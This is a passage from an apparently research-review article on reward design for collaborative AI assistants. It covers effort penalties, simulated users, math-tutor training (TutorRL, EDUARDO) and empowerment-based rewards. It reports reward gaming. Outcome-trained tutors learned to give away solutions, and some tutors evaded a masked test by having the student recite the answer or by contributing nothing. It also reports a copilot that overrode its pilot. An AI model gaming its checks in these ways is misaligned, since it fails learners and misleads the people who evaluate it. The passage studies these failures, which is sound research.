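The two rows without an effort penalty use an outcome-only reward. On the writing task, the assistant with prediction training but no penalty continued every conversation to the six-turn limit. Adding the penalty cut the user's replies by 22% and the text they had to read by 31%, while the score fell by only 0.1, so the user's extra effort under the outcome-only reward had barely improved the product.

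The other results are less clear. With prediction training, the penalty reduced replies by 14% in coding, but the score dropped by 3.4 points. In maths, it didn't reduce replies, and the score dropped by 2.5 points. The standard errors are about 3 points in coding and 1.6 in maths, so neither drop is certain. Without prediction training, the penalty reduced replies by 15% in coding and only 2% in writing, with no clear effect on the scores.

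Prediction training on its own also reduced user replies in maths and coding, even though the reward didn't count effort. An assistant that catches its own mistakes saves the user from correcting them. But the maths figures include only conversations where the user had to reply at least once. Across all maths conversations, the version with both kinds of training averaged 1.78 visible turns, slightly more than the 1.73 for the version with neither.

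Zeng and colleagues also trained the same model on the penalised reward without the private drafting and revising. On the writing task, this assistant submitted its first draft, which scored 17.9. The researchers treat this as a failure to collaborate, and it is one for a user with a particular article in mind. But a user who just needs a passable article might prefer that draft to writing four replies for one that scores 19.1.

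Asking more questions did not improve the results either. The assistant with both kinds of training asked no questions in maths and few in coding, but questions made up a third of its actions in writing, where the opening request left most of the article unspecified. When Zeng and colleagues added a bonus that kept its choice of actions varied, it asked questions more often and scored lower in all three tasks, with a drop of 7 points in maths. This is a reason not to reward questions directly, even though Imai and colleagues found a high rate of them in productive sessions.

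### How a weight of 0.01 can decide an update

The effort cost $C$ can't exceed 1, so the penalty can't exceed 0.01, or one point in a hundred of task score. Even this small penalty has an effect, which may seem odd.

The explanation lies in the training algorithm, *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each request, the assistant holds four conversations, and the algorithm compares their rewards. The push that conversation $i$ receives, its *advantage*, is

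$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Suppose four maths conversations have effort costs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The table shows what happens if all four reach the right answer, and what happens if the one with the lowest effort gets it wrong.

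| Effort cost | Reward, all correct | Advantage | Reward, first wrong | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 | +1.16 | −0.002 | −1.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.996 | +0.39 | 0.996 | +0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.994 | −0.39 | 0.994 | +0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.992 | −1.16 | 0.992 | +0.50 |

When all four conversations succeed, their rewards differ only in effort, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns differences of a few thousandths into a full-sized update. Raising the effort penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1 would give almost the same advantages. With a weight of zero, the four rewards would be equal and the assistant would learn nothing from the group. When one conversation fails, the advantages depend almost entirely on correctness. The penalty therefore works as a tie-breaker, which is roughly what a developer would want if the product matters more than the user's effort.

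This depends on the division. Lambert's simpler baseline, which only subtracts an average, would give the easiest of the four successful conversations an advantage of just 0.004.

The tie-breaker also applies when all four conversations fail, so training most strongly encourages the one that failed with the least effort. On hard problems, this could train the assistant to give up early. That may partly explain why the maths score was lower with the penalty, though Zeng and colleagues didn't test this. A developer could avoid the problem by dropping the effort term whenever every attempt in a group fails.

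In writing tasks, the reading term reaches its cap at 900 tokens. The assistant with both kinds of training averaged 960, so in many of its conversations text beyond the cap did not reduce the reward any further.

### Fewer questions without a penalty

The best evidence that a reward needn't explicitly include effort comes from Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They trained an assistant to ask questions before it writes a prompt for an image-generation model.

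They start from the *value of information*, the amount by which the answer to a question improves the best result the assistant can produce. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ a possible question, $o$ the user's answer, $y$ the product and $U$ its value to the user, then

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

One of their examples is a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more. Suppose each question has two equally likely answers, and a perfect picture is worth 1, while one with the wrong table is worth 0.4 and one with the wrong food 0.9. Guessing the wood gives an expected value of 0.7 and asking gives 1, so the question is worth 0.3. The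 question about food is worth 0.05.

The formula leaves out the user's effort in answering a question. It never gives a question negative value, because the assistant could always ignore the answer, so an assistant guided by the formula alone has no reason to stop asking. The assistant needs either a penalty for each question, as in REVOIR, or a limit on the number of questions.

Pranav M R and colleagues limited how many questions the assistant could ask. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user who knew the whole description answered the assistant's questions without volunteering anything else. The assistant could ask up to one question per missing detail. The reward was the share of missing details that appeared in its final description, and did not account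 for time, length or satisfaction.

With a simulated user who answered every question, training raised the share of recovered details from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistant couldn't ask anything and had to guess, it recovered about 14% with or without training, so it had learned to ask better questions.

Pranav M R and colleagues also trained a version with an impatient simulated user, who could stop answering at any point, but saw no benefit. Even with impatient test users, this version recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users. They therefore used the patient-trained version in their experiment with people.

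In that experiment, 76 people each completed six rounds, 456 in all. In each round, they looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a picture like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Half of each person's rounds used the trained assistant, and half used the same model before training.

| Average per round | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
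| Time (seconds) | 534 | 440 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |

The descriptions and pictures were also closer to the originals after training. People therefore got better results with fewer questions and in 18% less time, even though the assistant's reward included neither the number of questions nor the time taken. An outcome-only reward does not necessarily waste the user's time.

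But after training, each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer, adjusted for differences between photographs. Training had limited the number of questions but not their length, so the assistant could recover more details by asking longer questions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this pattern for a burden that training does not restrain. Limiting the number of questions can partly replace a penalty on that number, but not a penalty on words.

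People may also have answered fewer questions because the longer ones were tiring. Pranav M R and colleagues think it more likely that people stopped once they felt they had communicated enough, and the better pictures fit that explanation. The researchers didn't compare the assistant with one trained on an effort penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty would have saved more effort. The task was also unusually simple in one respect, because participants had a photograph showing what they wanted. The grant applicant, who hasn't yet decided what to argue, would need different questions.

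### Discounts and turn-wise rewards

A developer can also make time count by paying less for progress that comes later. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built eight training environments with simulated users, in which the assistant has to plan a trip, for instance, or guess what the user is thinking of. One way they score a conversation is

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j$$

where $r_j$ is the progress made in turn $j$, $T$ is the number of turns and $\gamma$ is at most 1. If the assistant makes all its progress in the turn that solves the task, setting $\gamma$ to 0.9 has the same effect on its expected reward as a user with a 10% chance of giving up after each question. The discount doesn't depend on how the simulated user behaves, which makes it easier to control.

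Qian and colleagues found that how they scored whole conversations mattered more than how they divided the reward among turns. They report that their assistants could do even better with real users than with simulated ones, but according to Pranav M R and colleagues, only five people took part. One of the eight environments trains the assistant to persuade the user to change their mind, so including a user in training doesn't by itself favour the user's agency.

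Sun and colleagues (2025) train for productivity, proactivity and personalization together. Zeng and colleagues say this method rewards particular aspects of collaboration beyond support for the task, while their own relies on predicting what the user will say.

*Turn-wise rewards* address a different problem, credit assignment. In *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a second model to estimate each turn's contribution from the final scores, then divide each conversation's final score in those proportions. If the product scores 0.8 and the estimated shares of three turns are 60%, 30% and 10%, the turns receive 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08.

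In document writing, similarity to the reference was 44.8 with this method, compared with 37.4 when the same algorithm gave every turn the whole score. The estimates also matched experts' choices of the best and worst turns in 48 of 64 cases. But however the method divides the 0.8 among the turns, the total still depends on the product. The only part of the reward that measures the process is a small length penalty of 0.005 per thousand tokens, and the assistant's output in document writing rose from about 420 tokens to 1,040. The "math tutoring" task has a similar limit, because its score depends on whether the assistant reaches the right answer, not on whether the student learns anything.

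### Do simulated users behave like people?

All these methods rely on a simulated user in place of a person. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) orders existing simulators from cooperative users with a clear task to vague, emotional users with distinct personalities. Most of the training described so far used cooperative ones.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. People sent short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and they got angry when the agent made mistakes. Simulators were politer and gave more information at the start. The agent completed 63.6% of the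 tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

The simulated user, GPT-5.1, also rated the quality of the interactions higher than people did, with the largest gap in how human the agent seemed. If an assistant asks the same question twice, a simulated user will probably answer politely again, whereas a real user would complain, as one of CollabLLM's users did.

The simulators are better at ranking assistants than at imitating people. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 real conversations about mathematics problems and documents, and compared the human ratings with ratings from simulated conversations. The correlation was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. Giving the simulator a profile of the person's knowledge, preferences and writing style raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. However, the profiles came from the person's own conversation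 with an assistant, so a developer needs real conversations before using this method. People's ratings also varied a great deal, and in 42% of the cases where two people worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of ten.

None of this directly shows how an unrealistic simulator affects the assistant trained with it. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of the same small model with different simulators and keeping everything else the same. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, which is the usual method. Another was trained on real users' messages. Then 283 people wrote texts with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

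People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator 58.1% of the time. During training, the first assistant's score with the role-playing simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but the same assistant scored only 72.9 with the realistic simulator. Using a larger model for the role-playing didn't help, but a larger version of the realistic simulator produced a better assistant.

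This is hard to reconcile with CollabLLM and *Learning to Clarify*, which both used role-playing simulators and still helped people. The type of task may explain some of the difference. On a separate benchmark, Suh and colleagues found that the realistic simulator made the most difference in creative writing and no significant difference in mathematics or coding. A simulated user needs to be more lifelike to react to a story than to supply facts about a photograph. But CollabLLM's participants were also writing, so the task can't be the whole explanation. The reward may also have mattered, since CollabLLM's included effort and interactivity, whereas Suh and colleagues used AI judges' ratings of response quality.

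Training a simulator on real messages doesn't always work either. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, a small simulator trained in much the same way resembled people less than most general-purpose models did, apparently because it couldn't follow the detailed instructions for its role. A developer would have to compare a simulator with people separately for each kind of task.

### What a simulated user doesn't experience

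Reading a fourth long draft takes a person time and effort, but a simulator would not get tired, even if its messages were indistinguishable from a person's. Fatigue therefore affects training only if the developer programs it in. *Learning to Clarify* set its impatient user's patience at random before the conversation began, regardless of how useful the questions turned out to be. Real participants, by contrast, answered fewer questions from the better assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest making a simulated user's patience depend on how much important information is still missing.

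Understanding is harder to include in the reward. In Zeng and colleagues' tasks, the simulated user has the reference information from the start, so it has nothing to learn from the conversation. To reward explanations, a developer would need either a simulated student who starts without the knowledge and acquires it realistically, or a real person who is tested without help. A simulator can fill in a questionnaire about ownership, but its answers would be predictions of what people say. No study described here has checked such predictions against people's own answers.

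These methods usually approximate the user's time by counting tokens or turns. In the photograph experiment, people exchanged 37% more words with the trained assistant but finished 94 seconds sooner. A token penalty would have lowered that assistant's reward even though it saved people time.

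## Training for the user's learning: tutors and decision aids

Researchers who reward a mathematics tutor for what its student learns have mostly used a small language model as the student and tested that model after the conversation. They still have to decide how much the tutor should help, a question teachers debated long before language models existed.

### The assistance dilemma

In 2007 the education researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this problem the *assistance dilemma*. Students who get too little help get stuck, while those who get too much learn little because the tutor did the work. Some people in the debate favour direct instruction and drill, and others favour letting students discover things for themselves. *Assistance dilemma*, an entry by the learning-research group LearnLab, suggests that neither side will win and that the best amount of help depends on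 the lesson's goal and what the student already knows. If so, any fixed rule about giving answers will be wrong for some students.

### TutorRL: a reward that favours telling

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small model to tutor another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in mathematics. Their method is known as TutorRL. They chose problems that the student model solved between 1% and 60% of the time on its own. After the conversation, the student attempts the same problem several times with everything the tutor wrote still in view. Judge models also read the conversation and reject it if the tutor gave away the solution or was unhelpful. The reward is

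$$R = S - \lambda L$$

where $S$ is the share of the student's final attempts that are correct, $L$ is 1 if any judge rejects the conversation and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the developer chooses.

With $\lambda = 0$ this is an outcome-only reward, and the easiest way to raise it is to state the answer for the student to copy. Suppose good hints would bring $S$ to 0.6 and stating the answer would bring it to 0.95. Hints then score higher only if $\lambda$ is above 0.35. On a harder problem, where hints only bring $S$ to 0.2, $\lambda$ has to be above 0.75. Setting $\lambda$ above 1 makes every accepted conversation score higher than every rejected one, but it may also make the tutor too cautious to be much help.

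Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors with a range of weights and tested them on 500 new problems:

| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| $\lambda = 1.0$ | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| $\lambda = 1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1% |
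| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Judges' verdict only | 7.6 | 3.4% |

Training on the student's success alone tripled the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution. In the grant example, an outcome-only reward scored the two conversations the same, but here it trained the tutor to stop teaching. Tutors trained with a low penalty also learned to give the solution away in pieces, until the student only had to do a sum like 2 + 3.

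The penalty clearly reduces how often the tutor gives away solutions, but a larger weight doesn't always reduce it more. The tutor with a weight of 0.75 gave away fewer solutions than those with 1.0 and 1.25, so a developer would have to find a good weight by trial and error. The middle column doesn't measure learning, because a student who copies the answer counts as having solved the problem. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test of learning would be given later and use different problems, and that they haven't tried the tutors with real students.

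### EDUARDO: a new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test so that telling the student the answer would no longer help. Their method, EDUARDO, uses the same student model and 8,671 pairs of problems. The tutor helps the student with one problem in each pair, and the test uses the other, which has the same structure but different numbers or a different story. In one pair, the tutor helps the student find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and the student then has to do the same for 34,034 on the test.

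In a *masked near-transfer test*, the student first attempts the test problem 16 times without help, which gives a starting success rate $p_{\text{pre}}$. After the conversation it makes another 16 attempts, which give $p_{\text{post}}$. This time it can see its own messages from the conversation, but "(hidden)" replaces each of the tutor's. If the tutor just announced that the answer was 53, that wouldn't help, because the student can't see the message and the test problem has a different answer.

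The main part of the reward is the *normalized gain*, the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}$$

A student whose rate rises from 0.25 to 0.55 has a gain of $0.30/0.75 = 0.40$. So does one whose rate rises from 0.70 to 0.82, because each has closed 40% of the gap to a perfect score. If the student gets worse, the reward is the plain difference between the two rates. Long replies reduce the reward for a positive gain. If every reply were 300 tokens, twice the budget, the reward for a gain of 0.40 would be 0.20.

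During development, some tutors got around the test. One way was to tell the student the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which put the answer in the student's own messages, where the mask didn't remove it. Another was to say nothing of substance and get credit for whatever the student worked out alone.

EDUARDO therefore adds two pass-or-fail gates, which a judge model applies to the whole conversation. The first requires the tutor to say only correct things, correct the student's mistakes, and avoid getting the student to recite something. The second fails the tutor for giving away the solution, which includes stating the answer before the student does, naming the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaving only arithmetic to do. Giving away the key step in the form of a question also fails. A conversation that fails either gate gets −0.2, however large the gain.

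### Why a better test didn't stop the telling

Macina and colleagues trained one small tutor with the full method and three more, each with one part missing, to find out what each part contributed. The last column gives the share of 500 tutoring conversations in which a separate grading model ranked the tutor's next reply above the human teacher's.

| Training | Simulated gain | Solution handed over | Preferred to the teacher |
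|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without masking | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

The 13% is unreliable because more than a quarter of that tutor's replies were empty when they reached the student, and an empty reply can't reveal anything.

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, yet the student's gain was almost the same. The new test was a better measure of the outcome and removed the incentive to give away the solution. But it still rewarded telling and teaching about equally, so training did not discourage the tutor's existing habit of telling.

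The choice of test still seems to have made some difference. With the gates in place, the tutor handed over the solution in 47% of conversations when the test used the same problem and 31% when it used a new one. But each version was trained only once, at one model size, so some of these differences may be luck. No version combined TutorRL's original test with no gates, so the comparison can't show how much the new test improves on the old one. Even with the full method, the small tutor handed over the solution in almost a third of conversations. The largest tutor did so in about 9%, almost the same as before training.

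The equal gains may also be due more to the simulated student than to learning. The student is a *frozen* model, meaning that its parameters don't change during the conversation. It "learns" only by having useful text in view, and copying a solution may give it much the same text as working one out. But in the Turkish high school, human students who could get answers from an open chatbot did worse on the exam than those with a guided tutor. A reward based on real students' exam results would have distinguished the open chatbot from the guided tutor without any gates.

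A ban on handing over the solution isn't always good for human learners either. In Cao and colleagues' trial, students who got the correct answer immediately did better on the final test than those who got hints first, so the second gate would have penalised the more effective method.

### What the tutor learned to do, and what it stopped doing

The reward didn't name any teaching technique, so changes in the largest tutor's behaviour show what worked under this test. Requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9% of the tutor's moves to 22%, and guiding questions from 23% to 41%. Explaining fell from 19% to 4%, partly because of the gates. Macina and colleagues suggest that the tutor asks for justification because doing so makes the student write down reasoning that will still be visible during the test.

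The tutor also stopped asking students to work independently. Teachers gradually withdraw their help so that students can manage later problems alone, but in this training each conversation covers one problem, and the test comes straight after it. The reward therefore undervalues independence, which helps with later problems, just as a next-turn reward undervalues a question whose benefit comes three turns later. Training over a series of problems with a test at the end might fix this, though it would be harder to work out which of the tutor's replies had helped.

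Conversations grew longer too. The largest tutor averaged 9.5 replies per conversation, up from 7.1 before training, and nearly half of its conversations reached the turn limit. The reward penalises long replies but not additional ones, and the student is simulated by a frozen model, which doesn't reproduce the impatience a real student might feel.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on a trial of Google's LearnLM in British schools, where human tutors supervised its messages. The tutors changed about a quarter of them, and 44% of those changes were to the pace, often because LearnLM had kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. One tutor described pupils who had the right answer and just wanted to leave while LearnLM kept asking them to think more deeply.

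Good instructions can achieve much of what EDUARDO's training does. On a benchmark of simulated tutoring conversations, an AI judge scored the largest EDUARDO tutor 0.44 out of 1 for pushing students to reason rigorously, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48. When the prompt explained what the benchmark rewarded, EDUARDO rose to 0.67 and Claude to 0.92. EDUARDO's advantages are that it behaves fairly well without such a prompt and needs far less hidden reasoning before each reply.

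Tutoring is also an easier case than most assistance, because nobody needs the answer itself. The grant applicant does need an application, but the second gate would fail any assistant that drafted one. The test might still be useful if a developer hid the assistant's messages, asked the applicant which control group a slightly different study would need, and added the result to the application's score. The assistant could then write the draft, but it would also be rewarded for helping the applicant understand it.

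### Decision aids that learn from people's answers

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) studied people instead of simulated students in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as Daniel, a 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. An AI could recommend a set and explain why, give only the explanation ("pilates supports flexibility goals"), offer its recommendation on request, or stay silent. The training changed only which of these four options a person got for each question, not what the AI wrote.

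*Offline* reinforcement learning works from existing records, so the system doesn't experiment on anyone while it learns. To create the records, 142 people answered 24 questions each with a randomly chosen kind of help, and took short tests without help before, between and after. The reward for each question was

$$r = (1 - \beta)\,p + \beta\,d$$

where $p$ is 1 if the person answered correctly at the time, and $d$ is 1 if they later answered an unaided question about the same concept correctly. Setting $\beta$ to 0 trains for accuracy, and setting it to 1 trains for learning. The algorithm, called Q-learning, estimates the long-run reward of each kind of help in each of 64 situations and then always picks the best. A situation includes whether the AI's advice is right, how much the person seems to know, and their *need for cognition*, a personality measure of how willing they are to think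 hard when they don't have to.

Buçinca and colleagues then tested the resulting policies on new people, 316 in one experiment and 964 in another. In both experiments, people made better decisions with the policy trained for accuracy than when they always got a recommendation and an explanation. In the first, people with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time with this policy, compared with 71% for the AI alone. The policy achieved this largely by withholding help when the AI was wrong, which was possible because the researchers had given it data on when the AI was wrong. A real decision aid would have only an estimate of its own reliability, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

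Training policies to improve people's learning mostly didn't work. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition did better on the later test with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy, but people with a high need for cognition learned about the same amount with either. In the second, larger experiment, neither group showed a significant difference. The learning policy also never significantly outperformed the simplest baseline, which always gave a recommendation and an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues count this as support for their hypothesis that trained policies would do at least as well as the baselines, but a policy with no effect on learning could also meet that criterion.

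They suggest that people had too little practice in the second experiment, with 15 questions instead of 21, and that the explanations gave facts about exercises without showing how to weigh one goal against another. The training data were also limited. The 142 people gave 3,408 answers during practice but only 852 on the tests afterward, and anyone could get half of those right by guessing. Perhaps none of the four kinds of help teaches very much, in which case no policy could do well by choosing among them. The one positive result may also have been partly due to chance.

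People's feelings were again a poor guide to how much they had learned. In the second experiment, people with a high need for cognition thought they had learned more with the accuracy policy than with the learning policy, though their test scores didn't differ significantly. People with a low need for cognition learned more when they always got only the explanation than when they also got the recommendation, but they made more mistakes when the AI was wrong.

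### When accuracy alone is a reason to teach

Such a conflict can fade over a longer period. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti and Donahue, 2025) analyses an algorithm that chooses which facts a person sees before they make a prediction. It can show facts the person already knows how to use, or more informative ones that they will misjudge at first.

Suppose familiar facts lead to correct decisions 70% of the time. More informative facts lead to correct decisions 60% of the time for the first five decisions, and 80% once the person has learned to use them. After five decisions, the familiar facts have produced more correct decisions on average, 3.5 compared with 3. The two are level at 7 after ten decisions, and the informative facts are ahead 15 to 14 after twenty. Noti and Donahue find the same pattern in their model. An algorithm that gives more weight to later decisions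 selects more informative facts, and the person learns more as a result, even though the algorithm is optimized only for accurate decisions.

An outcome-only reward can therefore favour teaching if it covers enough of the user's future work and the quality of that work depends on what the user knows. The second condition fails when the assistant can do the whole job every time. If a researcher will always have an assistant to write their grant applications, what they know affects only the interview, so a reward based on twenty applications would favour teaching no more than a reward based on one.

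### Few trials with human learners

Hardly anyone has trained an assistant to help people learn and then checked whether they learned more. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutors published up to August 2026. Ten measured human learning, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Fifteen trained or optimised a tutor, and only one of those measured what people learned.

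In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei and analysed the results of 770 students. All students had the same chatbot, which was instructed not to give answers until the student had made a real effort. Half of the students, chosen at random, worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each next problem. It estimated each student's mastery from their serious attempts at a problem and their questions to the chatbot, simulated many possible sequences of problems, and picked the one with the best predicted performance.

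On a written exam with no devices, the algorithm's group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the algorithm's group spent more time and made more attempts on them. In a statistical analysis, this extra effort accounts for nearly the whole gain, though Chung and colleagues don't treat that as proof that the effort caused it.

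This is the best evidence so far that optimising for learning can help people, but the algorithm only chose the problems and didn't affect what the chatbot wrote. The evidence is therefore less relevant to assistants like the grant applicant's, which can't swap the applicant's task for an easier one.

Some work also addresses physical skills. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a coach that shares control of a racing drone with a learner and steps back as the learner improves. In a study with 33 people, participants learned significantly more with this coach than with other AI coaching methods. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes similar assistance that accounts for its own effect on the user's skill.

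The number of conversations needed is a major obstacle to training a tutor's replies on people's test results. A typical EDUARDO run uses about 25,600 of them, each followed by 16 test attempts. For comparison, *StudentBench* (2026), a large study of 13 AI tutors for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, had 2,383 participants. (It found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains.)

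A study of that size could still test whether the tutors that do best with simulated students also teach people the most. They may not, because in Macina and colleagues' experiments, every competent tutor had a simulated gain between 0.19 and 0.29, and even tutors that gave away the solution in more than 80% of conversations had gains of 0.13 or 0.14.

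## Training for empowerment: rewards for the user's control over what follows

A tutor can be rewarded based on a mathematics test because the problems have right answers, but a user's agency can't be scored this way. Researchers who want to reward agency have used *empowerment*, a measure from information theory based on how many different futures a person can choose between.

### Four outcomes, two bits

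In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed the measure as a goal that would suit any animal or robot. They argue that sugar helps a bacterium and money helps a person because both leave more options open. Counting the available actions would overstate the options, since different actions can have the same result.

They therefore treat the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a sequence of actions $A$, and what it senses some steps later, $S$, is the message that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

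$$\mathcal{C} = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S)$$

Here $I(A;S)$ is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits that $S$ reveals about $A$. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions.

Suppose the researcher can ask for any of four arguments in the grant application, and the assistant reliably writes the one they ask for. The finished application then shows which of the four requests the researcher made, so empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If two of the requests lead to the same application, there are only three outcomes, and empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. If the assistant writes the same application whatever the researcher asks for, empowerment is zero.

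The measure does not account for whether the options are worth having. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an animal that lives in the dark but can produce a flash its own eyes can see. Maximising empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash had no use.

### Helping without guessing the goal

In an assistance game, the assistant has to infer what the person wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) is designed to avoid this step because a wrong guess can do harm. In one simulation, heavy blocks surround a person who is trying to reach a particular square, and the assistant can move the blocks.

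An assistant that inferred the goal from the person's movements always succeeded when one of its two candidate squares was right. When the right square was missing from its candidates, it succeeded only 55% of the time. Sometimes it put a block on the real goal, and the person then waited beside the block, giving no further clues. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when goal inference had the right candidates. Goal inference is therefore better if the list of candidates is short and includes the real goal.

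For real users, Du and colleagues added empowerment to an ordinary reward:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, with help from an AI copilot that couldn't see the flags. One copilot learned from a reward for landing at the goal, which is close to outcome-only. The other also received an empowerment bonus. Computing the true channel capacity would have taken too long, so the program instead simulated ten random sequences of controls at each moment and based the bonus on how widely the lander's final positions varied.

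People landed successfully 17% of the time with the first copilot and 33% with the second. This is one of the few experiments with people described so far that compare assistants differing only in their reward, and the broader reward also produced the better outcome.

It's less clear that people had more control. They rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other copilot, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Participants' comments suggest that the empowerment copilot steadied the lander partly by limiting their use of the side thrusters. This is consistent with the bonus, which measures how controllable the lander is, regardless of who controls it.

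The weight $c$ also had to be small. With a large weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, presumably because the lander can't go anywhere else once it lands.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the random simulations with a measure that works in more complex settings. Their assistant maximises

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

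where $s_t$ is the current state, $a_t^H$ is the person's action, $s^+$ is a state some time later, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. To estimate this, they train one model to predict the future from the current state and both players' actions, and a second model to do so without the person's action. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two predictions. If putting an onion in a pot raises the chance of a finished soup from 10% to 40%, for instance, that outcome contributes $\log_2(0.4/0.1) = 2$ bits.

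The assistant played Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner rather than a real person. In a cramped kitchen, the average score was 91 with this assistant, 69 with one that moved at random, and 39 with one that tried to infer the partner's reward. In another kitchen, the assistant learned to wait for its partner to put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, although a second pot was almost full. A reward for finished soups alone would probably have favoured the second pot.

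*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls the 2005 definition *potential* empowerment, because it measures the most influence a person could have. Myers and colleagues instead maximise *effective* empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does. A researcher who always picks the same one of four arguments still has 2 bits of potential empowerment, but their effective empowerment at that step is zero, because an action that is certain in advance carries no information. The training score therefore measures how much people vary their choices as well as how many choices they have.

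Myers and colleagues also prove that high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward across everything the person might want. They assume that the assistant looks far enough ahead, that the person can eventually reach any state, and that the possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. For a written document, this last assumption means that the person is as likely to want a page of random letters as a finished application. Because the guarantee is an average over all goals, it also doesn't ensure any level of reward for a particular user's goal.

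### Empower: write the predictable part, then stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant that suggests the next piece of code as someone types. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part based on a wrong assumption. The method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

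Training starts from a finished program, which the method cuts at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely each following token was, given the text before it. The method keeps the longest continuation for which

$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\text{continuation} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability of the whole continuation and $\eta$ is a threshold in bits. The assistant learns to produce this continuation and nothing more. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the threshold is 1 bit:

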